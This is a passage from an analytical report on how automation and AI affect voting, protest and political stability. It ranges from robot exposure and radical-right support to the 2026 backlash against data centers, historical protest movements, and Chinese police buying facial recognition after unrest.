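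According to Bocconi, the researchers' university, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technology were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, since these parties averaged about 5 percent support in the data. The gap between the most and least exposed people was about 3 points in Lombardy, Italy, in 2006, and as much as 6.5 points in northern France in 2002, where exposure was more unequal.

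The result held after the researchers accounted for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. In an earlier version, Anelli and his coauthors used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, to keep the influence of a country's own politics on its robot adoption from biasing the estimate.

People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. In the World Bank comparison of protests, dissatisfaction with democracy predicted unrest. But people who doubt that they can influence politics are less likely to protest, so it isn't clear whether exposure to automation made protest more likely.

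Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of labor unions is part of the reason the reaction to automation favored the right, and that they were collecting data to test this. If they are correct, clerks who lose work to AI might turn left in a country with strong unions and right in a country without them.

### Imports, immigrants and machines

Imports had similar political effects in the United States. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared places that faced more competition from Chinese imports with places that faced less. The more exposed places became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress and shifted toward Republican presidential candidates.

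Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Similar economic losses thus pushed voters apart along racial lines, which supports the concern that job losses from AI could deepen existing divisions.

People who lose work to machines often blame trade or immigration. Research cited in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that workers still blame these, rather than automation, for their insecurity, and that this sustains support for economic nationalism and the far right.

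One likely reason is that politicians talk more about foreigners than about machines. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, but he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which machines had taken over. Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around jobs lost to technology and failed to win broad support. Politicians can also offer a simple remedy for imports or immigration, such as a tariff or a border wall. Robots usually belong to local employers that voters want to keep in town, and restricting the robots might drive those employers away.

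Some people do blame machines for lost jobs. In a 2014 survey of 1,002 Americans aged 25 to 54 who weren't working, 35 percent said one reason was that technology had replaced jobs, slightly more than the 32 percent who cited jobs going overseas. In a 2017 survey, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even when the machines are better and cheaper. The problem may therefore be that no major party has campaigned on automation, more than that voters overlook it.

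AI could change this, because the people who lose work to it may live in different places and support a different party. After the 2018 congressional elections, Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* compared districts by how many of their workers' tasks existing technology could automate. Democrats represented 4 of the 50 most exposed districts and all of the 50 least exposed. Recent maps of AI exposure show nearly the opposite pattern.

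### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Antoniades and colleagues studied whether AI had already affected an American election. They measured local demand for labor by the number of job vacancies per unemployed person, and used millions of job advertisements to estimate how much of it came from AI jobs. Where demand from AI jobs was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 3.4 percentage points relative to other places between 2020 and 2024. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

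AI companies may hire in places that were already becoming more Democratic. The researchers tried to account for this with a method like the one Frey and colleagues used for robots. They combined each county's mix of occupations with the sudden growth in demand for AI skills after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No county could have caused that release, so they treated the local effects as close to random. They also repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before businesses had widely adopted AI, to check whether these counties had already been moving toward the Democrats.

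Researchers propose two explanations for the link between AI jobs and support for Joe Biden. Voters may have rewarded his party because the local economy was doing well. In survey data, moderates accounted for most of the additional support for Biden, and they also reported less unemployment and a better opinion of the economy. AI jobs may also have attracted more educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

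The size of the effect is still hard to believe. One standard deviation is an increase of about 0.1 percent in the share of vacancies that are for AI jobs. If that means one more AI job per thousand vacancies, a county with 10,000 vacancies would have ten more. In a county with 100,000 voters, an effect of 3.4 percentage points is 3,400 votes. Ten jobs can't directly account for that many votes, so AI hiring either accompanied a much broader local boom or indicated something else about these counties.

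The researchers accounted for robots, imports, the pandemic and local economic changes. But places with many AI jobs also have many graduates, who may have reacted differently to other events between 2020 and 2024, such as high inflation. The comparison with 2016 to 2020 can't rule out causes that arose only after 2020.

The study also gives little evidence about how people would vote if AI took their jobs. It counts vacancies for workers with AI skills, so the imaginary region's claims clerks would show up in its results only if new AI jobs had improved the economy around them. And it covers only one election, held under a Democratic president. If voters were rewarding the president's party for a strong economy, AI hiring would help Republicans under a Republican president, and layoffs would hurt them. If AI jobs mainly attracted Democratic voters, the effect would favor Democrats whoever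 was president.

Evidence from western Europe supports the view that people's expectations about AI matter more for their politics than their exposure to it does. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that workers in more exposed occupations tended to expect better pay and job prospects, and to be less supportive of redistribution and the left. Their views might change quickly if they began losing jobs.

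### What people do when they hear about job losses

Since AI hasn't yet displaced many workers, researchers have used experiments to study reactions to the prospect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that AI able to replace many jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060, respectively. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the change was imminent weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Many may have treated it as just another prediction, which is much easier to ignore than layoffs nearby.

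For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, while a control group read none. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and which policies they preferred. As a measure of action, they also chose whether to support one of three petitions.

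In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The statements changed these demands in mostly predictable ways:

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

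All three statements slightly increased support for a group of redistributive policies that included higher minimum wages, a universal income and more generous unemployment benefits. Because even the optimistic statement did this, fear of losing work can't be the only cause. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, which made the threat more personal by showing workers a video of an AI system doing their occupation's main task. The video affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution.

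Political statements about AI made people less willing overall to sign a petition, with the optimistic and balanced statements lowering willingness by about 3 percentage points. The statements also reduced polarization, because the negative one had more effect on people who had viewed AI positively, and the optimistic one on people who had viewed it negatively. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties avoid the subject, since a party that campaigned on AI might change people's opinions without gaining active supporters.

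Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers.

There is little sign that the prospect of automation drives people to populists who promise to protect them. Battiston and colleagues cite research that found automation and AI didn't increase support for candidates willing to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad did. This fits the history of robots and votes, in which the parties that gained support talked mainly about foreigners.

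The prospect of job losses seems to damage trust in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy than people who thought it created them, even after accounting for political views and personal background.

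To test whether the belief caused the dissatisfaction, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. According to LMU, a university in Munich, some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labor, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. The first group trusted democratic institutions less and was less willing to engage politically with AI. Because the experiment compared these two groups with each other, part of the difference may have come from the text about job creation raising trust.

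These experiments measure reactions to a short text, so they can't show how people react to losing a job. The effect of a text may fade within days, while unemployment can last for months and affect a whole family. But the experiments suggest that fear of AI can weaken trust in democracy before many people have lost work, and that it may lead people to withdraw from politics rather than fight.

### A primary in New York

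On June 23, 2026, candidates endorsed by New York City's democratic socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defeated established Democratic members of Congress in several primary elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, argued that AI helped explain the result. He pointed out that Manhattan is among the counties most exposed to AI, and that many of its voters are well-paid professionals with reason to worry about their jobs. Brookings had warned three weeks earlier that America's most Democratic counties might have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era.

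This is a journalist's interpretation, and Brookings made no claim about why people voted as they did. Everyone in Manhattan has the same county exposure score, so the score can't explain why some people there voted for Mamdani's candidates and others didn't. New Yorkers could also have voted for them because of high rents or dissatisfaction with their representatives. Researchers could better test the interpretation by comparing neighborhoods whose residents have similar ages, incomes and education but different exposure, or by asking voters whether AI had affected their choice.

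Lichtenberg's account also fits poorly with the study of the 2024 election, in which AI hiring seemed to help the party in power. Both could be true if professionals prospered in 2024 and had become afraid by 2026.

### Which findings concern instability

Only the riots meet the definition of political instability. The modern studies concern votes, petitions and opinions:

| Evidence | What people did | Bearing on instability |
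|---|---|---|
| Swing riots | Arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities | Direct: mass unrest and violence |
| Luddites | Machine breaking that led the government to send in the army | Direct: political violence |
| Robots in the United States | Voted more for Trump | None: a change of vote |
| Robots in western Europe | Voted more for the radical right and became less satisfied with democracy | Indirect, through dissatisfaction |
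| Chinese imports | Voted for more ideological candidates | Indirect, if politics becomes more factional |
| AI hiring | Voted more for the Democrats | None: a change of vote |
| Experiments on AI and jobs | Wanted different policies, trusted democracy less and were less willing to act | Mixed: less trust, but also less action |
| New York primary | Replaced members of Congress | None: a change of vote |

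Elections may have replaced riots as a way for workers to resist machines. Factory workers in 2016 could vote, unlike the farm laborers of 1830, and they did so instead of burning factories. But they also had unemployment benefits, and robots took a much smaller share of their income than threshing machines took from farm laborers in winter. None of these studies compares similar workers with and without the vote, so they can't show how much of the calm was due to elections.

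## How unrest can slow AI deployment

People who want to stop a technology need power over it or a way to frighten someone who has that power. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that some rulers have blocked technology that would have made their countries richer and given the rulers more to tax, because economic change can cost rulers their power. It can, for instance, enrich rivals or draw discontented people into cities.

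Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and a new technology would raise that to 120. The probabilities below are invented, but the pattern is the one Acemoglu and Robinson describe:

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the technology | Chance with it | Expected income without it | Expected income with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100% | 98% | 100 | 117.6 | Allow |
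| Shaky | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 | Block |
| Already facing strong rivals | 50% | 48% | 50 | 57.6 | Allow |

Rulers are most tempted to block new technology when they have a lot of power and a real chance of losing it. Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary, which held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century because they feared revolution.

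In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that European rulers and craft guilds held back labor-saving machines for centuries, partly because displaced workers might riot. Because today's workers can vote, Frey thinks they could hold back automation, which the Luddites failed to do.

Acemoglu and Robinson gave a reason for doubt in an earlier paper, *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000). People who lose income but hold political power can do better by allowing the technology and taxing the gains. This works only if they trust the government to pay them. Most people in the British survey expected AI's gains to go to investors and large companies, and voters who expect that may prefer to block AI.

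### The revolt against data centers

A claims clerk in the imaginary region can't stop her employer from buying an AI system, but she and her neighbors may be able to keep the data center from being built. It needs land, water, power and permits, which in the United States come mainly from local and state authorities. MPR News (2026) quotes Darrell West of Brookings as saying that the federal government has no real role in permitting new data centers.

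Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both totals include projects that were only delayed, so much of this investment may still go ahead.

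*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that 833 groups in 49 states opposed data centers by the spring, about twice as many as at the end of 2025. Some of the organizers are new to politics, but *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organizers have fought this battle for years. Rural Texans have also joined in. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organizer from El Paso says they are angry at officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving data centers tax breaks. The state's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

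Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. President Trump has defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*), but many Republican candidates broke with him. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Power bills are the most common worry. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 77 percent of Americans worried that data centers would raise electricity costs, and half feared AI could cost someone in their household a job, so at least 27 percent had both worries. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. If so, people whose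 job prospects are quietly shrinking can act on that anxiety by voting on data centers.

Opinion of data centers has also worsened quickly. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who think the costs outweigh the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 76 percent less than a year later, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. But only 10 percent of voters in the same poll put data centers among their top two issues.

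### The November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) gives a slightly different count of 46 successful or probably successful measures, at least 17 of which ban large data centers outright.

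Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages. Voters approved all ten, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

The governors' races matter more for the industry because a governor can stop permits across a state. Winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico had promised to stop or pause data center construction, and those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Ruddock cautions that voters also cared about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement, so the results can't show how many races data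 centers decided.

About 40 percent of the country's pending data-center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, according to figures Stock and Thornton cite from Cleanview, a market intelligence company. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45 percent of planned capacity is in states likely to impose restrictions. Both figures measure capacity exposed to new restrictions, and they greatly overstate how much the country will lose because they include projects that already have permits.

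The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to estimate the actual delays, project by project. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, gives the firm's forecast for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the firm's October estimate for local moratoriums, which excludes the statewide pause in Texas.

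| American data-center capacity | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Due to open in 2027 | 38 |
| Due to open in 2028 | 62.2 |
| Due in 2028 in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | About 30 |
| In areas with local moratoriums, October 2026 | About 21 |
| Likely to be delayed by those moratoriums | About 2.3, in three projects |

More than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay only about 11 percent of the data center capacity in the places they covered, because most didn't apply to the site, permit or period needed to delay a project. Little can stop the data centers due in 2027, since about three-quarters of that year's capacity in the 20 largest states is already under construction.

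Statewide pauses are harder to avoid, and Texas accounts for almost 19 gigawatts, or nearly 30 percent, of the capacity due in 2028. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted environmental permits for data centers on September 21. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest in a series of steps to slow development before the election. Abbott resembles the shaky ruler in the table, except that he feared angry voters rather than rivals enriched by the technology. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the speed of the build-out.

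The halt was short. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that regulators were reviewing permits again by November 18. They had already approved a major permit for SpaceX, according to *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026). But Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

If her moratorium lasts until the legislative session ends on May 31, it will run for about four and a half months. If the state's 2028 capacity is due in equal monthly amounts and every project slips by the full pause, about 7 gigawatts (18.7 × 4.5 ÷ 12) would move from 2028 to 2029, or 11 percent of the additions expected nationwide in 2028. The actual delay would probably be smaller, because some projects won't need a permit in those months. It could be larger if the pause lasts until new laws take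 effect in late summer.

### Costs, laws, reputations and refusals

Opponents can slow data centers without blocking any. If a developer has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent interest, a six-month delay costs $400 million in interest alone. Many politicians want developers to pay for grid upgrades, change their cooling systems or negotiate agreements with nearby towns. Cameron reports that a strategist at J.P. Morgan expects the political resistance to lengthen negotiations, raise costs and cause further delays.

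On the Thursday after the election, the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 6.4 percent. Stock and Thornton attribute the fall to investors expecting tighter regulation. If share prices stay low, companies could find it more expensive to raise money, though a one-day fall doesn't show that prices will stay low.

Unrest can slow AI deployment for longer when it leads to new laws or changes who regulates utilities. State legislators filed more than 300 data-center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In July, New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centers, according to GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026). In Georgia, where power bills were a central issue, Democrats won a majority on the commission that regulates utilities, which gives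 them influence over how much data centers pay for power long after protests end.

Companies also worry about their reputations. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reports that they have tried to win back the public since the election. Developers have begun offering credits on household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept their plans secret from residents. These concessions make a project more expensive, but they are meant to let it go ahead.

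Workers can refuse to use AI or to build it. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts walked out for three days in 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Both groups had strong unions and could shut down their industries. A claims clerk probably has no union, and refusing to work may not help her if her employer already wants her to leave.

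The people who develop AI have more leverage because they are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The work continued at other companies, including Palantir. By 2026, employee-led groups were also campaigning for stronger oversight of AI, though with much less money than the industry's political committees.

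At their strongest, these channels reinforce one another. When one site is delayed, nervous lenders charge more for the next, which makes it easier to defeat. A governor who sees a colleague lose an election over data centers may pause construction before anyone asks for it. If most states do this at once, companies will have trouble finding enough places to build.

### What changed in Washington

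Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, and Senator Ed Markey has said technology executives will receive many subpoenas. The AI industry's political committees spent millions on the election but, according to Ruddock, gained little from it, so legislators may now be less afraid to oppose the industry.

After the election, President Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature. Congress also can't easily satisfy people who object to a particular building, since it doesn't issue the permits.

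The main national safety commitments came before the vote. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

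If the companies keep these promises, outsiders will be able to catch some careless decisions. Unless Congress turns the promises into law, a company that breaks them can be embarrassed but not fined. The accord came five weeks before an election in which AI was a prominent issue, so public anger may have encouraged both sides to sign. But the timing alone doesn't establish that, and none of the commitments reported by Reuters deals with water, power bills or jobs, which most of the protesters were angry about.

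### Building somewhere else

A company that loses one site can look for another or go to court. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against a $7 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital (Lord, 2026, *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*). The developer sued, and the township settled. On June 1, 2026, Michigan's governor joined the chief executives of all three companies at the ground-breaking (Lim, 2026, *AI backlash*).

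Lordstown, Ohio, faces a similar lawsuit over a proposed $3.6 billion data center, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The developer argues that it filed its plan before the village enacted its ban. A small town may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions at stake.

Companies can also build abroad. GZERO Media reports that many developing countries welcome data centers as a source of economic growth, and that people in Asia and Latin America are much more enthusiastic about AI than North Americans are. But moving is slow and expensive because a large site needs reliable power and many scarce chips. Companies could also face opposition abroad. Activists in Visakhapatnam, India, have protested against Google's planned $15 billion complex there because they fear for the city's water supply, and the Canadian city of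 Mississauga has paused new AI data centers.

Even a company that couldn't move elsewhere could meet all the protesters' demands without making its AI any safer. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air quality and property rights, none of which would require anyone to test a model. A town council has no authority over how OpenAI tests its models and no staff who could judge the results.

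There is also some public demand for safety. Stanciuc mentions polls in Iowa and Ohio in which voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. But those voters live in many places and have no local permit to withhold, so organizing is as hard for them as it is for graduates whose jobs never opened.

### Reactors and crops

Nuclear power is a clear case of protest slowing a technology that governments wanted. In February 1975, farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, and the utility never built it. Austria completed a reactor at Zwentendorf, but 50.5 percent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never produced power.

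Antinuclear protest didn't work everywhere. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Herbert Kitschelt, 1986) compares movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The French movement was large, but the centralized government kept building reactors. In the United States and West Germany, opponents had many chances to cause delays through courts, licensing hearings and local authorities. Data center construction in the United States also depends on many local decisions, so by this reasoning the country is one of the easier places to obstruct it.

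American utilities canceled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s partly because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, did more than any protest to tighten safety rules. A data-center boom could end similarly, with protesters getting credit for cancellations caused more by disappointing profits than by protests.

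Germany's phase-out of nuclear power harmed some people who had no say in the decision. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the power lost when reactors closed after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimate that the closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

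European opposition to genetically modified crops had a different result because consumers could refuse to buy the product. In the late 1990s, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, activists tore up test fields, and the European Union stopped approving new modified crops until 2004. Since 2015, member governments have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have. European farmers grow almost no modified crops apart from one type of insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

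Yet Europe imports tens of millions of tons of soy products a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. Cultivation moved to Brazil, Argentina and the United States, just as data centers might move elsewhere. Research moved too. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the technology.

European farmers gave up some benefits. Klümper and Qaim (2014) reviewed 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* and found that the crops had raised yields by 22 percent and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe's loss was probably smaller than these averages.

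But the protesters did get stricter rules. The European Union requires a safety assessment before anyone can sell a genetically modified crop, and labels on food that contains one. Shoppers worried about whether the food was safe, so politicians responded with safety rules. Opponents of data centers mostly complain about bills and water, so the laws they get will probably address those issues. A movement against AI could produce safety rules if its members feared the AI itself, for instance after an accident that hurt many people.

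### When protest backfires

Protest can also strengthen the protesters' opponents. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In presidential elections, counties near nonviolent protests shifted 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points toward the Democrats, who were by then the party more favorable to civil rights. Nonviolent protest was especially effective when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern turned to crime and disorder.

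Omar Wasow estimated the effect of violent protests on votes by using the weather in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and where it rained was largely a matter of chance. He found that violent protests probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide, and the estimate assumes that April's rain affected November's votes only through the riots.

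Violence doesn't always backfire. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in a 2019 study that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, support for public school spending rose among both Black and white voters in the city. English voters who lived near the Swing riots also became more likely to elect reformers. The effect may depend on whether the people watching sympathize with the rioters' complaint. Most Americans already oppose data centers near their homes, so opponents who turned to violence would risk losing majority support.

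A few people have turned to violence over AI. In April 2026, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. A few days later, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

These attacks are too few to count as mass unrest. They clearly didn't ruin the campaign against data centers, which lost nearly everywhere they were on the ballot seven months later. But a deadly attack might ruin it. Politicians who want to protect the industry could then treat its critics as a security problem, and companies would have a good reason to keep the locations of their sites secret again. Opponents have won nearly all their victories through hearings, petitions and elections.

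### How strong the brake is

Unrest has slowed data center construction modestly so far. Local moratoriums have delayed few projects, and it is too late for them to change much in 2027. Statewide pauses could push a noticeable share of 2028's capacity into 2029, particularly if the Texas pause lasts a long time. A lasting reduction would require many large states to refuse data centers for years, and most of the new governors have promised only a pause. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* predicted that defeats for the industry's supporters would encourage more moratoriums, so more states could still adopt them.

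There is little sign that unrest is slowing the adoption of AI. The share of American businesses using it kept rising during 2026, even as the revolt against data centers spread. If 7 of the roughly 100 gigawatts of data center capacity due in 2027 and 2028 arrived late, computing might become more expensive, but an insurer could still afford software that replaces its claims clerks. Strong unions can slow adoption in their own industries, and the Swing riots may have slowed the spread of threshing machines in parts of rural England. But most of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens don't have a union, and there is no machine they could break.

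The evidence that unrest helps is weakest for safety standards. The September accord is the best candidate, but it is voluntary and its link to the protests is uncertain. Europe's rules on genetically modified crops show that public anger can lead to safety testing when people are angry about safety, but Americans have so far organized mostly against data centers.

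## How unrest can speed up reckless deployment

Unrest can also give governments and companies reasons to hurry. A frightened government may buy AI to watch its citizens, an employer facing a strike may replace the strikers with it, and a company that expects a ban may release its product before the ban takes effect. Faster adoption isn't always more reckless, so the claim that people in a hurry skip safety checks needs separate evidence. Researchers have studied how fast AI is adopted much more than how recklessly.

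### Buying AI to keep control

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied how local police there respond to unrest. It matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

The researchers tracked each prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city, by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

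Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used weather as an instrument for unrest. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens nearby, but it probably has no other effect on what the police buy months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. The estimated effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simple estimate. But the result depends partly on how the algorithm randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 runs was 0.24, so the lower estimates are safer to rely on.

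The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation change toward weather that favors unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same change raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The effect fell by more than half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras without AI made no difference. After buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of recruits desk jobs.

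Police didn't buy AI at random, so the prefectures where they bought it might have been calmer because they had better governments. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI that schools, hospitals and public banks had bought, and found that it didn't clearly reduce unrest. In the simplest version of the analysis, the one-quarter reduction for police AI is barely statistically significant.

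The contracts helped the companies too. A company that won its first police contract in a place with above-median unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The police contractors released about 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, than companies that won their first contracts from nonpolice agencies in places with similar unrest. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which lets other governments buy technology that Chinese police helped pay for.

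This is good evidence that unrest can speed up the deployment of one kind of AI in one autocracy. Beraja and colleagues caution that China doesn't owe its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

The study has no data on recklessness. A count of software products doesn't show how carefully anyone tested them, or how many innocent people the police stopped because of a false match. Police who buy a system within three months of a protest may not have had time to check it, but they may have bought a mature product. When a system identifies protesters accurately, the harm is intentional, so more testing would only make the repression more effective.

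Democracies could also turn to surveillance. McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) that the American government can buy citizens' location, spending and browsing records without a warrant, and that AI makes it cheap to analyze them all. McGuire wants legal limits on this. A government that feared riots would be less willing to accept them, though nobody has shown that unrest has led an American agency to buy more AI.

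### Replacing workers who strike

In the 1820s, English factory owners facing a strike by cotton spinners hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a machine that could do more of the spinners' work. He patented his self-acting mule in 1825. The machine led to new, lower-paid jobs, and wages also fell for spinners who used the older hand mule.

To test whether this was part of a pattern, Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, compared the number of strike reports in *The Times* of London from 1790 to 1850 with patents in the same industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents across all industries and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The link in textiles became much stronger after Parliament legalized unions in 1824. From then on, each additional report was associated with a further 7.6 percent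 increase.

Wages and output didn't explain the link. Inventors also turned toward tasks done by workers who had not organized before, which fits the idea that employers wanted to depend less on union members. Strikes predicted more patents in the top quarter for quality, but not more in the top 5 percent, so they may have encouraged useful improvements more than breakthroughs.

The study is a preliminary draft, and it measures invention rather than use. Factories often adopted a machine long after its inventor patented it. This gap helps explain how labor conflict could speed up invention in textiles while the Swing riots may have slowed the spread of new machines on farms. A mill owner could pay an engineer in another town to design a machine, but a farmer had to keep his threshing machine where his neighbors could burn it.

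Modern evidence is more mixed. *The robots strike back* (2026), which covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017, found no conclusive evidence that strikes directly predict robot use. Strikes were associated with more automation where labor relations were lightly regulated, but slowed it where relations were more regulated and cooperative. The United States is closer to the first group, though its dockworkers have shown that a strong union can still win limits on automation.

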